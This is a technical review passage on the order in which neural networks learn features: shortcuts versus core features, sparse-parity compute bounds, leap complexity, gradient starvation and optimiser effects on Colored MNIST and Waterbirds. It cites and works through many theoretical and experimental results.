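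Language models appear to follow a similar order. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) summarises two results from 2025. Michaelov and colleagues found that a model's predictions first reflect how common each word is, then how common word pairs are, then three-word sequences. Chang and Bergen found a small part of the network, formed early in training, that predicts the next word from the current one alone. After "New", for example, it would favour "York" whatever the rest of the sentence was about. The pattern held across model sizes and architectures.

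### Simple patterns or frequent ones

Biderman and colleagues also raise an objection to this whole line of work. Networks may first learn the most common patterns in the training data, and those patterns may happen to be simple because of how nature works or how people collect data.

The language results don't show whether networks learn some features first because they are simpler or because they are more common. A pair of words is never more common than either word in it, so the order from single words to pairs to triples is an order of frequency as well as of simplicity. The linear calculation doesn't separate the two either, because the strength s is an average over the training set, and a relationship that holds in more examples usually has a larger s.

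Some synthetic datasets separate frequency from simplicity. Shah and colleagues' networks relied on the simple number even though each banded number indicated the label in more of the examples. In *Sliding down the stairs*, all three differences are properties of the same class, so none is rarer than the others, but the network still learned them one at a time. Frequency alone can't explain these results. It may still explain much of what happens on photographs and text, where none of the experiments above varied frequency and simplicity independently.

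### Colour before digit

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, tracked a shortcut and a core feature during training on Colored MNIST. In their version, the network must tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Colour is a shortcut with an agreement rate of 90%, because 90% of the low digits are red and 90% of the high digits are green.

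The network learned colour quickly, and the digit became the dominant feature only later. With clean images, therefore, training for more steps greatly reduced the network's reliance on the colour shortcut. Li and colleagues attribute this order to variance. Differences in colour account for 25.43% of the variation in the images, and differences between the two digit groups account for 16.61%. They prove that, under certain conditions, a wide two-layer network initially learns fastest along the main directions of variation in the data.

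When they added random noise to the images, reliance on colour increased, although the noise carried no information about the label. Part of their explanation is that noise hides weak features before strong ones. Suppose that a feature has strength β in the table of similarities between training examples, and that random noise of size σ disturbs the table. In a large dataset, the squared overlap between the feature's true direction and the direction that remains visible is

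overlap = 1 − σ²/β² if β > σ, and 0 otherwise

If colour has strength 3 and the digit has strength 2, noise of size 1 leaves overlaps of 0.89 for colour and 0.75 for the digit. Noise of size 2 reduces these to 0.56 and 0. The formula concerns noise in the similarities, so it applies to noisy pixels only by analogy.

Colour predicts the wrong label for the minority images, and the network can fit these images either by learning digits or by memorising each image's noise. Memorising them removes much of the pressure to learn digits. Training on fresh images might restore that pressure, but more passes over the same images would not.

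Li and colleagues model the competition as a game in which each training example is a player. An example's strategy is the feature through which its gradient mainly changes the network, and its payoff is how much its own loss falls. Strategies with higher payoffs spread, though examples occasionally switch at random. In this model, training on the whole dataset at every step leads all examples to the shortcut strategy, while training on small random batches can lead them all to the core strategy.

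These results depend on strong assumptions. The model starts with a network already divided into one part for colour and another for digits, and the effect of noise is largely assumed. A noise parameter τ multiplies all feature learning by e^(−τt), so more noise ends feature learning sooner. In a simulation that started the shortcut at 0.4 and the core feature at 0.02, the core feature overtook the shortcut when τ was 0.3 but not when τ was 0.8. High noise therefore acts like a smaller step budget, in that learning ends while the shortcut is still ahead.

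The experiment on batches modestly supports the game. Full-batch training and training with batches of 128 both brought the training loss to zero, so both runs had enough steps to fit the training data. Accuracy on new images from the same source was 97.1% with full batches and 98.1% with small ones. A network that used only colour would score 90%, so both networks had learned a good deal about digits. If every error fell on a minority image, minority accuracy would be about 71% with full batches and 81% with small ones.

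### An optimiser without this order

The order in which a network learns features also depends on the optimiser. The gradient for a layer's weights is a matrix that can be split into separate directions, each with its own size. Gradient descent moves the weights furthest along the directions with the largest sizes. Muon, another optimiser, makes all the sizes roughly equal before each step.

Dragutinović and colleagues analyse an idealised version that makes the sizes exactly equal and leaves out momentum, the running average of past gradients that Muon also uses. In the two-layer linear network, u and v then grow at the same constant speed for every component until the component is complete. Starting from almost zero, the response is

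a(t) = min(t², s)

At t = 1, the components with strengths 4 and 1 have both reached a response of 1. The weak component is then fully learned, while the strong one is a quarter learned and finishes at t = 2. The two optimisers measure time differently, so only the order of learning is comparable. The network no longer has to finish learning the strong component before it makes progress on the weak one, so a step budget no longer keeps the network from learning the weak components.

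This helps if the core feature is the weak component, but it can hurt if the weak component is the shortcut. Dragutinović and colleagues tested both cases on MNIST with the actual Muon optimiser. They added one bright pixel to each training image, in a position that revealed the digit, so the pixel and the handwriting were each enough to identify the label. They then tested small convolutional networks on images without the pixel and on images where the pixel's position matched the wrong digit.

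With the pixel at its standard brightness, the network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) relied on the handwriting for longer than the one trained with Muon. At the end of training, the SGD network followed the handwriting more often than the pixel when they conflicted, and the Muon network did the opposite. Training for 100 passes instead of 10 did not reverse either preference. In this experiment, the networks learned the core feature (the handwriting) first, so stopping early prevented them from picking up the shortcut (the pixel). Simple classifiers trained on each network's last hidden layer could identify both features perfectly, so the networks differed in how much weight their outputs gave to each feature.

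As the pixel got brighter, SGD lost its advantage and Muon scored higher. Muon also scored higher when only 95% or 90% of the training images contained the pixel. Adam did worse than SGD when the pixel was dimmer, which qualifies the finding in *The Rich and the Simple* that Adam relied less on the shortcut. These scores are each network's best during training, and someone without shortcut-free test images would not know when to stop training to get them.

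Yunis found that Muon did not get networks to use the photographs in Shah and colleagues' combined images, where the digit is the easier feature. By this account, it should have helped there too. Perhaps equalizing the update sizes does little for a feature that barely appears in the early gradients.

Losing the order may also make a network generalise worse. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a small transformer to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. When trained with SGD, it could also count in steps of −2, which it had never seen, almost as well as in steps of 2, but when trained with Muon it was poor at steps of −2. SGD's advantage disappeared when they switched to cross-entropy loss, added layer normalisation, or added the fully connected layers that transformers normally have. Large language models use all three, so the result may not carry over to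 them.

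## The computation needed to find a complex feature

On Colored MNIST, training for more steps was enough for the network to rely more on the digit than on the colour. Learning other core features takes far more computation, even when a small dataset contains enough information to identify them and the network is large enough to represent them. Researchers study this problem using sparse parity, a task for which they can estimate how much computation gradient descent needs.

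### Sparse parity

The input is a list of n numbers, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The label is the product of k of these numbers, and the network has to work out which k. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) compares the task to a light bulb with n switches, only k of which are connected. Flipping any one of the connected switches always changes whether the light is on.

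Suppose that k is 4 and the label is x₁x₂x₃x₄. Given x₁, x₂ and x₃, the label is either x₄ or −x₄. Since x₄ is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so is the label. The same holds for any set of inputs that leaves out at least one of the four. A classifier that multiplies three of the right inputs is correct half the time, and so is one that multiplies three wrong ones. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all possible combinations of input values, so the accuracy of a wrong guess does not show which of its inputs are right, as Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*.

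Very little data is enough to identify the right set. With n = 50, there are 230,300 possible sets of four inputs. Each wrong set has about a one-in-a-billion chance of fitting 30 random examples, so the chance that any of them fits is less than 1 in 4,600. The hard part is finding the set that fits. If every label is correct, Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving simultaneous equations, finds it quickly. If some labels are wrong, that method fails. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition* (2025) notes that the running time of every known algorithm for the noisy problem grows as n to a power proportional to k.

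### A bound on four resources

Edelman and colleagues adapt a 1998 argument by Michael Kearns about algorithms that receive averages over the data, each with a small error, and never see individual examples. Noisy gradient descent fits this description, because each entry of the gradient is an average. Their bound applies when

(r × T) / (τ² × δ) ≤ ½ × C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs out of n. When the inequality holds, there is at least one parity for which, with probability at least 1 − δ, the weights move for all T steps exactly as they would if every label were zero, so the network learns nothing about that parity.

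| Symbol | Meaning | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| r | Number of parameters | Each step measures one average per parameter |
| T | Number of steps | Each step takes new measurements |
| τ | Tolerance, the largest error in a gradient entry | About 1/τ² examples per gradient give this accuracy |
| δ | Probability of success over random starting weights | A small δ is acceptable to someone who can restart about 1/δ times |

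The proof splits the gradient entry for each parameter into a part that does not depend on the labels and a part that does. The second part is the correlation between the label and how strongly the network's output responds to that parameter, which is a function of the input. Edelman and colleagues assume that this response never exceeds 1. Because different parities are uncorrelated, the response's squared correlations with all C(n, k) of them add up to at most 1, so they average at most 1/C(n, k). For parities of four inputs out of 50, a typical correlation is therefore at most about 1/480, or 0.002.

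A run takes r × T such measurements. The proof evaluates them along the path training would follow if every label were zero, so the functions do not depend on which parity is the target. If r × T/C(n, k) is small enough compared with τ² × δ, then for at least one parity all the correlations will probably be smaller than the errors. These errors can then cancel the label's influence completely.

With 50 inputs, there are 50 possible one-input rules and 230,300 possible four-input rules, so the right-hand side of the inequality is 25 and 115,150 respectively. Suppose that each gradient entry is accurate to 0.1, which takes on the order of 100 examples per step, and that succeeding half the time is enough. There is then some four-input parity that training cannot learn at that success rate if parameters × steps is at most 575. A network with one hidden layer of ten units has 521 parameters on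 this task, so the bound rules out success in one step but not in two. For the one-input rule, the bound does not exclude any network size or number of steps.

Real networks need far more than two steps to learn a four-input parity. The ratio of 230,300 to 50, about 4,600, compares two lower bounds and does not mean that the four-input rule takes 4,600 times as long to learn. The bound also assumes independent inputs. If a 51st input matches the label 90% of the time, it is correlated with the product of the four core inputs, and the label affects the gradient through this shortcut from the first step. (Whether the shortcut then slows the search for the core inputs is a separate question.)

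We can read the bound as a minimum for total training compute. Multiplying parameters, steps and examples per gradient gives roughly the amount of arithmetic in one run, and dividing by δ accounts for restarts. More compute can therefore remove this obstacle, but the amount needed grows roughly as nᵏ.

### Progress while the loss is flat

Networks can learn small parities in practice. Barak and colleagues trained a range of architectures on parities of two to four inputs out of 10, 20 or 30, with fresh examples at every step. Nearly all the architectures learned the parities within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of runs at one or more learning rates. This held for every batch size, loss function and kind of random start tested. In most runs, accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then rose suddenly.

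Barak and colleagues found that the gradient contains a faint signal about the right inputs from the start of training. If the network searched for them at random, some runs would finish almost immediately, but none of a million did.

A single ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1 is active when its inputs add up to more than zero. With a simple loss, the size of the gradient for weight i is the average of label × xᵢ, counting examples on which the unit is inactive as zero. If xᵢ is one of the four core inputs, it cancels out of the label, because xᵢ × xᵢ = 1, and leaves a product of three inputs. If it is any other input, the result is a product of five. Whether the unit is active is slightly correlated with a product of three inputs, and even less with a product of five, so the core weights get larger gradients.

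For n = 51 and k = 4, the exact formula gives a push of about 0.00115 on the core weights and 0.00007 on the others. The random error from a batch of 128 examples is about 0.06, more than 50 times the larger push, so a single step looks like noise and the push becomes visible only over many steps.

Barak and colleagues measured this progress by tracking the largest change in any weight since the start of training. This change grew steadily while the loss stayed flat, and it distinguished these runs from runs on random labels. They also proved that, for an idealised network, nearly all of the training time passes before the error falls below 49%. The loss plateaus in *Sliding down the stairs* also hid progress.

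### Exchanging width, data, steps and luck

A program that tests every set of k inputs shows how the resources can replace one another. If it tests the sets one after another, it needs only a few dozen examples but about C(n, k) steps. It can save steps by testing many sets in parallel, which takes more parameters. It can also save steps by testing only a random tenth of the sets, but then it succeeds only a tenth of the time.

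Edelman and colleagues prove a similar tradeoff between data and a network's width, the number of units in its hidden layer. In their construction, each hidden unit starts with a weight of 1 on s random inputs and 0 on the rest. If those s inputs include all k core inputs, the unit needs about sᵏ⁻¹ examples to learn which ones are core, instead of nᵏ⁻¹, because there are only s inputs to distinguish among.

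If a feature depends on four core inputs out of 50, a unit that starts with 25 inputs has all four about one time in 18, while a unit that starts with 17 has all four about one time in 97. The network with 17 inputs per unit must therefore be about five times wider, but it needs only about a third as many examples. This tradeoff exists only if the weights move far enough to change the network's features. If they stay so close to their starting values that a fixed kernel describes training, the network needs about nᵏ examples however wide it is.

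Edelman and colleagues tested whether ordinary training allows the same exchange, using about 200,000 training runs on parities of three or four inputs out of 50 to 300. They varied the width from 10 to 100,000 units and the dataset size from 100 to 1,000,000 examples, with 50 runs for each combination. Each run had up to 100,000 steps with batches of 32 and counted as a success if the error on new examples fell to 10% or less.

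Wide networks succeeded on datasets far smaller than nᵏ, including some on which narrower networks always failed. Extra width raised the success rate and reduced the number of training steps needed. With barely enough data, the successful networks took many more steps and fitted their training examples long before they did well on new ones, a delay known as grokking. These networks therefore continued to learn usefully after memorising the training set, whereas the ResNet-50 on Waterbirds largely stopped doing so. The parity runs used weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights after the training loss is low.

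In some settings, the success rate fell as the dataset grew, then rose again as it grew further. Edelman and colleagues found that this effect depends on the strength of the weight decay, but they do not explain it.

When fresh data are unlimited, width is worth less. On parities of three inputs out of 40, Barak and colleagues found that beyond a certain width, larger networks no longer learned faster. (Width matters in other ways when a network learns a mixture of tasks.)

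Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, argue that the number of units is the wrong thing to count, because many units may compute nearly the same function. Their "effective width" is the number of independent directions needed to approximate all the units' outputs. For parities, they find that the smallest effective width at which the label can influence the gradient is, up to logarithmic factors and treating weights that differ only in sign as the same,

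effective width ≈ nᵏ⁻¹ × τ²

A less diverse network needs more accurate gradients. Finding the core inputs takes much more width than representing the answer once they are found, which takes a width of only about k. In small experiments with three core inputs out of 10, increasing the effective width kept making the network fit the training data faster, but beyond a certain point it no longer made the network generalise sooner.

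### Staircases and leaps

A complex feature costs much less if a network can learn it in parts. Compare two targets, where the label is now a number instead of a class:

f = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄

g = x₁x₂x₃x₄

Both functions depend on the same four inputs. In f, x₁ is correlated with the label on its own, so the network learns it quickly. Then x₁x₂ contains only one input the network hasn't learned, and once it has learned x₂, the same is true of x₁x₂x₃. Functions like f are called staircases. In g, no single input is correlated with the label, so the network has to find all four together.

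Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure this difference with a quantity called the leap. To find it, put the terms in the order that keeps the number of new inputs per term as small as possible. The leap is the largest number of new inputs that any one term adds. It is 1 for f and 4 for g. For x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇ it is also 4, because the last term adds x₄ to x₇. They conjecture that online training takes about

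steps ≈ n^(leap − 1), or n if the leap is 1

With 50 inputs, that is about 50 steps for f and 125,000 for g, before constants and logarithmic factors.

Abbe and colleagues tested the idea on a target with 100 inputs and four terms: x₁ alone, then the products of the first five, nine and fourteen inputs. The network learned the terms in that order, with a plateau in the error before each new term. The conjecture remains unproved in general, but they proved a version for certain functions of normally distributed inputs, using two-layer networks and a modified procedure that trains one layer at a time. They had shown earlier, in *The merged-staircase property* (2022), that a leap of 1 is necessary and nearly sufficient for a wide two-layer network to learn from a number of examples proportional to n.

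The same order appears in functions very unlike parities. According to *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026), a network learning the sum of two ReLU units first finds the direction midway between them, which has a leap of 1, and then the direction that separates them, which has a leap of 2.

An easy feature shortens the search only if it shares inputs with the hard one. The target x₅ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ still has a leap of 4, because knowing x₅ does not help to find the other four inputs. Similarly, learning to detect water may do little to help a network recognise a bird.

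### How far the results extend

The four-resource bound lets an adversary choose the errors in the gradient, and it guarantees only that some parity is hard, without showing which one. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, remove both limitations for large parities. They prove that ordinary ReLU networks with one hidden layer and random starting weights need a number of steps exponential in k to learn any given parity of k inputs, even when the errors are random. The result applies only when k is more than 72 times a logarithm that grows with the network's size and the training time, so it does not cover four-input parities. They note that specially built networks can avoid this difficulty by performing Gaussian elimination internally.

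For some features, a different algorithm would not help much either. In *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE*, Vardi (2026) proves, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that no algorithm can learn all functions of k unknown inputs, not only parities, much faster than by trying every set of k inputs. This holds when k grows with n and the algorithm must work for any distribution of inputs.

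A slight change in the data can remove the need for this extra computation. Suppose that each input is +1 three quarters of the time instead of half. The label x₁x₂x₃x₄ is then +1 in 56% of cases when x₁ is +1, and in 44% when x₁ is −1. Irrelevant inputs have no correlation with the label, so x₁ can now be identified as relevant on its own. Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025), in *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions*, prove that randomly shifting the input probabilities in this way lets a two-layer network learn any function of a few inputs from about n² examples, however large the function's leap was before the shift.

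The order of the examples can matter too. *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel, 2026) studies data in which each example differs from the previous one in at most one input. If the label changes, the input that changed must be a core input. A network whose loss compares consecutive examples can use this to learn from a number of examples roughly proportional to n. Large-batch training with a standard loss gains no comparable benefit.

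Reusing data can also help. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) reports that using each batch just twice lets networks start to learn many functions whose leap is too large to learn in a single pass. The result is for normally distributed inputs, so it does not apply directly to parities.

### Parities and natural tasks

Parity is an extreme case because finding only some of the relevant bits doesn't help predict the label. Most natural features have parts that are useful on their own. For example, a bill or a webbed foot is a clue that a bird is a waterbird. This makes the task more like a staircase, which can be learned one step at a time. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) suggests one possible reason, which is that physical processes often build structure step by step from small scales to large ones.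 It also cautions that a deep network may be able to represent such a feature efficiently and still fail to learn it efficiently.

To connect parities to real data, Edelman and colleagues trained networks on 16 classification tasks that use tables, such as spreadsheets of measurements. Like parities, these tasks often have many irrelevant inputs and labels that change abruptly when a relevant input changes. Wider networks nearly always did better, even on small samples of the data. Starting each unit with only a few active inputs helped on some tasks. A few of the networks beat well-tuned random forests, a strong method for tables that combines many decision trees. These results suggest that training methods developed on parities are useful elsewhere. They aren't evidence that the tables contain parities, because width could help for other reasons.

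Barak and colleagues leave open how often tasks such as language processing and programming contain parity-like searches. The theory can explain why some features take much longer to learn than a shortcut, but without an estimate of the leap of a natural core feature, it cannot predict how many steps a network needs to learn to recognise a waterbird.

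## How a learned shortcut slows the learning of the core feature

Once a network has learned a shortcut, it gets a weaker training signal about the core feature. With two classes and cross-entropy loss, each example's gradient is multiplied by one minus the probability the network assigns to the correct label. An example the network already classifies correctly with high confidence therefore adds little to the next step, whatever other features it contains.

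The Waterbirds classifier described earlier looks only at the background and assigns probability 0.95 to the matching label. At the start of training, it assigned probability 0.5 to each label, so every image had a factor of 0.5. Now the factor is 0.05 for majority images and 0.95 for minority images. The average factor is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, which is 19% of its initial value.

Each group supplies half of that remainder. The two halves cancel for the weight on the background, because the minority images push it down as hard as the majority images push it up. They add up for the weights that detect birds, since the bird indicates the right label in both groups. The network goes on learning about birds, but at about a fifth of the speed. If A is the agreement rate, the share of the signal that remains is

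remaining share = 4A(1 − A)

This is 96% at an agreement rate of 60% and 4% at 99%. More steps can make up for a weak signal unless the network first removes the remaining loss another way, such as by memorising the minority images.

### Gradient starvation

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). In their example, one feature appears in every member of a class and a second appears in only some. They proved that the common feature slows the learning of the rarer one.

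*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) studies features that differ in strength, using points on a plane arranged in two crescents. When no straight line separates the crescents, a network with 500 hidden units learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. When the crescents are shifted slightly, so that a narrow straight gap separates them, the network uses only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passes very close to the points. Longer training, Adam, weight decay and a different architecture all failed to restore the curved boundary. The horizontal coordinate alone classifies every point correctly, so hardly any loss remains for further training to reduce.

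Their theory covers very wide networks with a constant kernel. These networks learn each pattern independently under squared-error loss, but under cross-entropy loss the learning of one pattern affects the others, because an example's factor depends on everything the network has already learned about that example. They define feature 1 as starving feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger lowers the network's response to feature 2 at the end of training. They prove that starvation occurs for two slightly linked features of unequal strength in a network trained with weight decay. Since the definition refers to the end of training, more steps would not undo this kind of starvation. The theorem does not address learning speed, although people usually describe starvation as a slowdown.

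*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) does address speed, again for networks with a nearly constant kernel. It finds that the shortcut is ahead early in training if

shortcut strength × (2A − 1) > core strength

At an agreement rate of 95%, a shortcut only about 1.11 times as strong as the core feature is enough to put the expected loss below ln 2 (the loss of a coin flip) on the majority and above it on the minority for some initial period. The theorem does not give the length of that period.

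Pezeshki and colleagues also propose a remedy, spectral decoupling, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the square of the network's output. The penalty keeps the network from becoming very confident, so the majority examples continue to produce a gradient. They tested it on a version of Colored MNIST in which colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training, 68.4% with spectral decoupling, and 73.0% for a network trained on grey images. When the images contained only colour, both networks trained on coloured images used it to make their predictions, but the ordinary one did so with complete confidence. The network trained with spectral decoupling had therefore learned to use the digit as well as the colour.

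This result is weaker evidence of starvation than it looks. A quarter of the labels in this dataset are deliberately wrong, so the digit gives the right label only 75% of the time. Colour predicts the training labels better, so even an ideal learner would use it. Pezeshki and colleagues also used the test conditions to choose the strength of the penalty, as they did for the other methods they compared.

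### Varying how hard the shortcut is

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) measured the delay directly in *Complexity Matters*. Each input is a list of +1s and −1s. The core feature is a function of one group of entries, and it determines the label. The shortcut is a simpler function of a second group, and it agrees with the label at a chosen rate. The remaining entries are irrelevant. In some experiments both functions are parities, and in others both are staircases, whose sign gives the class.

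They trained a network with 100 hidden units on fresh examples, counting every 10,000 examples as an epoch. They recorded how many epochs the network took to reach a core correlation of 0.95, which corresponds to 97.5% accuracy on data where the shortcut is right half the time.

Simpler shortcuts delayed the core feature more, but even a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature delayed it substantially. The agreement rate made little difference up to about 80%, but beyond that the number of epochs needed rose steeply. Even at 99%, the network eventually learned the core function perfectly, so with unlimited fresh data, more training steps removed the errors in these experiments.

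The delay begins with a difference in the first gradients. For parities, Qiu and colleagues compare the gradient on the relevant weights with the gradient on irrelevant ones. With 51 inputs, a core parity of four inputs and a shortcut parity of two that agrees with the label 90% of the time, their formulas give about 0.046 for the shortcut and 0.0012 for the core feature. The shortcut's value is nearly 40 times larger, so the network learns it first. They then show that if one part of the network has fully learned the shortcut and the rest still outputs almost nothing, the gradient on the core weights falls to 4A(1 − A) times its normal size.

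The value of that formula falls smoothly, from 64% at an agreement rate of 80% to 36% at 90%, so it doesn't fully explain the sudden rise in training time. Qiu and colleagues suggest two further causes: the shortcut's first gradient exceeds the core feature's only above a certain agreement rate, and a high agreement rate makes it harder for gradient descent to unlearn the shortcut.

With a fixed dataset, the delay can become permanent. On 60,000 examples of a difficult staircase, the final core correlation was 0.76 (88% accuracy) when the shortcut was uninformative and 0.56 (78% accuracy) when it agreed with the label 90% of the time. Qiu and colleagues then retrained only the last layer, on data in which the shortcut was uninformative. This raised the correlation only to 0.62, so the shortcut had probably also harmed what the earlier layer learned. Many runs on parities with 20,000 examples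 also ended with a low core correlation.

### Shortcuts that remain in the network

In the Boolean experiments, hidden units that learned the shortcut early mostly stayed with it, while other units gradually learned the core feature. Qiu and colleagues found a similar division in image networks by retraining the last layer once to predict the bird and once to predict the background. On Waterbirds, the bird predictor relied on 135 units and the background predictor on 72, with only 6 in common.

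With staircases, the network learned parts of both features at the same time instead of one after the other. This is a problem for debiasing methods that use a network's early mistakes to find the minority.

At high agreement rates, the shortcut units remained after the network had learned the core feature, even with weight decay. At about 60%, they faded. To explain this, Qiu and colleagues treat the output as the sum of a core response c and a shortcut response s. The two add up on majority examples and oppose each other on minority examples, so the average loss is

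loss = A × ln(1 + e^−(c + s)) + (1 − A) × ln(1 + e^−(c − s))

When c is 0, the best value of s is ln(A/(1 − A)), or 2.94 at an agreement rate of 95%. As c grows, the best s falls towards half that value, 1.47. Qiu and colleagues write that s falls to zero, but in this formula only the shortcut's share of the output does. Keeping some of the shortcut therefore still lowers the loss after the network has learned the core feature thoroughly. Even with the shortcut, the network classifies minority examples correctly once c is larger than s.

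The slowdown also eases as c grows. At an agreement rate of 95%, the core gradient rises from 19% of its normal size to about 44%.

Both results assume that the shortcut units are stable, and their stability may depend on the learning rate. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) tracked individual units in a fully connected network trained on Colored MNIST with a high learning rate of 0.1. The units' use of colour grew, but large updates reset it, presumably when the network misclassified minority examples.

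### A theorem about XOR

Qiu and colleagues' analysis starts from a network that has already learned the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, follow training from random initial weights. Qiu and colleagues use λ for the agreement rate, while LaBonte and Muthukumar use it for the minority's share, 1 − A.

The input has d entries, each +1 or −1. The label is −x₁x₂, the exclusive-or (XOR), or parity, of the first two entries. The third entry is the shortcut, which equals the label with probability A. The remaining entries are random. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and ordinary stochastic gradient descent trains both layers on fresh batches with cross-entropy loss.

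According to the theorem, after about log(d)/η steps, where η is the learning rate, accuracy is close to 100% on the majority and close to 0% on the minority, and it approaches these values as d grows. Glasgow (2024) had shown that the same kind of network learns XOR in about that many steps when there is no shortcut.

The proof divides training into three phases:

- **Phase Ia.** Each hidden unit has an input weight on the shortcut and an output weight. Gradient descent pushes the input weight towards the sign of the output weight, so any weight that starts with the wrong sign has to pass through zero. This takes only about √(log d / d)/η steps.
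- **Phase Ib.** The shortcut weights now grow exponentially. The XOR weights also grow by a roughly constant factor per step, but they get a much smaller initial push, by a factor of about √d. The shortcut has a large head start and does not yet hold back the core feature. After about log(log d)/η steps, the network's answers match the shortcut on nearly every input.
- **Phase II.** This phase takes up most of the training. The network's output now favours the label that the shortcut indicates by roughly the same amount, γ, on every example. The shortcut weights grow at a rate proportional to A − 1/(1 + e^−γ), so they slow down as γ rises. The growth of the XOR weights shrinks roughly in proportion to e^−γ, and they hardly change.

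In the last phase, the shortcut stops growing when the network's confidence in it, 1/(1 + e^−γ), equals the agreement rate A. The theorem assumes that the minority's share shrinks faster than 1/log d as the input gets longer, so the shortcut does not reach this point and grows until the end of the run. The theorem also assumes small starting weights, a small learning rate, batches much larger than d, and a hidden layer wider than a power of log d.

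The network was trained for a fixed number of steps, so much longer training might still teach it XOR. But the result shows that enough training steps to learn the core feature alone can be too few when a shortcut is present.

### A minority that does not vanish

Real datasets have a fixed agreement rate, but LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence for that case. If the minority's share is constant, γ eventually overshoots its balance point and the shortcut weights begin to shrink, which lets the XOR weights grow. In simulations with 100 inputs and ten hidden units, the shortcut stayed dominant at an agreement rate of 90%. When the minority was large enough, several units learned XOR after about 500 steps, and the network eventually classified both groups perfectly. As in Qiu and colleagues' experiments, separate units learned the two features and the shortcut did not disappear.

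They also calculate when the core weight would overtake the shortcut weight in a simplified model of a single unit. With γ* = ln(A/(1 − A)) and a starting core weight of w₀,

crossing time = ln(√γ* / w₀) / (2A(1 − A)γ*)

Time here is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. For w₀ = 0.01, the formula gives these values:

| Agreement rate | Core gradient left once the shortcut is learned | Crossing time |
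|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 11 |
| 95% | 19% | 18 |
| 99% | 4% | 59 |
| 99.9% | 0.4% | 404 |

At a learning rate of 0.05, a crossing time of 18 corresponds to about 370 steps. More steps would remove the reliance on the shortcut in every row, but the number needed grows without limit as the agreement rate approaches 100%. The model is unreliable for weak shortcuts. At an agreement rate of 60%, it gives a crossing time of 21, longer than at 80%, because it ties the unit's output weight to the size of its shortcut weight.

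### When noise uses up the remaining loss

Fresh examples prevent memorisation in these simulations. With a fixed training set, the network can also fit the labels through irrelevant details. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, work out exactly when this delays or prevents learning of the core feature. In their setup, which has no shortcut, one weak core input determines the label and d noise inputs are unrelated to it. The model is linear in the noise inputs, but its response to the core input is the product of two weights, as in a two-layer linear network, which makes that response grow slowly at first.

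The noise weights quickly fit as much of the labels as they can. Let q be the share of the labels, measured by squared error, that they cannot fit. With n training examples and no weight decay, q is about 1 − d/n. The core response then grows at a rate proportional to q, and its final value is

final core response = 1 − weight decay / (ε × q), or 0 if this is negative

where ε is the size of the core input and 1 is the ideal response. With 400 examples and 360 noise inputs, q is about 0.1, so the noise makes core learning ten times slower. Without weight decay, the core response still reaches 1, and more steps are enough. But if ε is 0.01, a weight decay of 0.001 makes the final response zero. In Gning and Dohmatob's run with these settings, accuracy on new data never reached their 95% target.

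Without weight decay, q is zero if there are more noise inputs than examples. The model then uses the noise to fit every label, and accuracy on new data stays at chance however long training continues. More examples would help, because they raise q. Something similar may have happened to the ResNet-50 that fitted all 56 waterbirds on land, but this simple model can't confirm it.

### Reliance that fades with the logarithm of time

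Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, ask why a classifier would use a shortcut when the core feature is just as simple and always predicts the correct label. They study linear classifiers and find two causes, which they call statistical skew and geometric skew.

Statistical skew appears in a dataset with only two inputs. The core input always equals the label, +1 or −1, and the shortcut input equals it with probability A. An example's margin is its label times the classifier's output, so it is positive when the answer is right. If the weights are u for the core input and v for the shortcut, the margin is u + v on the majority and u − v on the minority. With the loss e^(−margin), which behaves much like cross-entropy when margins are large, the weights change at these rates:

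du/dt = A e^−(u + v) + (1 − A) e^−(u − v)

dv/dt = A e^−(u + v) − (1 − A) e^−(u − v)

The shortcut weight v stops growing when the two terms in the second equation are equal, at v = ½ ln(A/(1 − A)). The core weight u keeps growing, but only as the logarithm of time, because the gradients shrink as the margins rise. The ratio v/u therefore falls roughly as 1/ln t. At an agreement rate of 95%, it is about 0.24 at t = 1,000 and 0.11 at t = 1,000,000. Halving the ratio means roughly squaring the training time. Nagarajan and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds of this form for a broader class of tasks in which the core feature is always right.

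More steps help here, but the number needed soon becomes impractical. Whether the remaining reliance on the shortcut causes errors depends on the test data. In this small dataset, the classifier gets the minority right as soon as u exceeds v. But if the shortcut input were five times larger at test time, a v/u ratio of 0.24 would give wrong answers, while a ratio of 0.11 would not.

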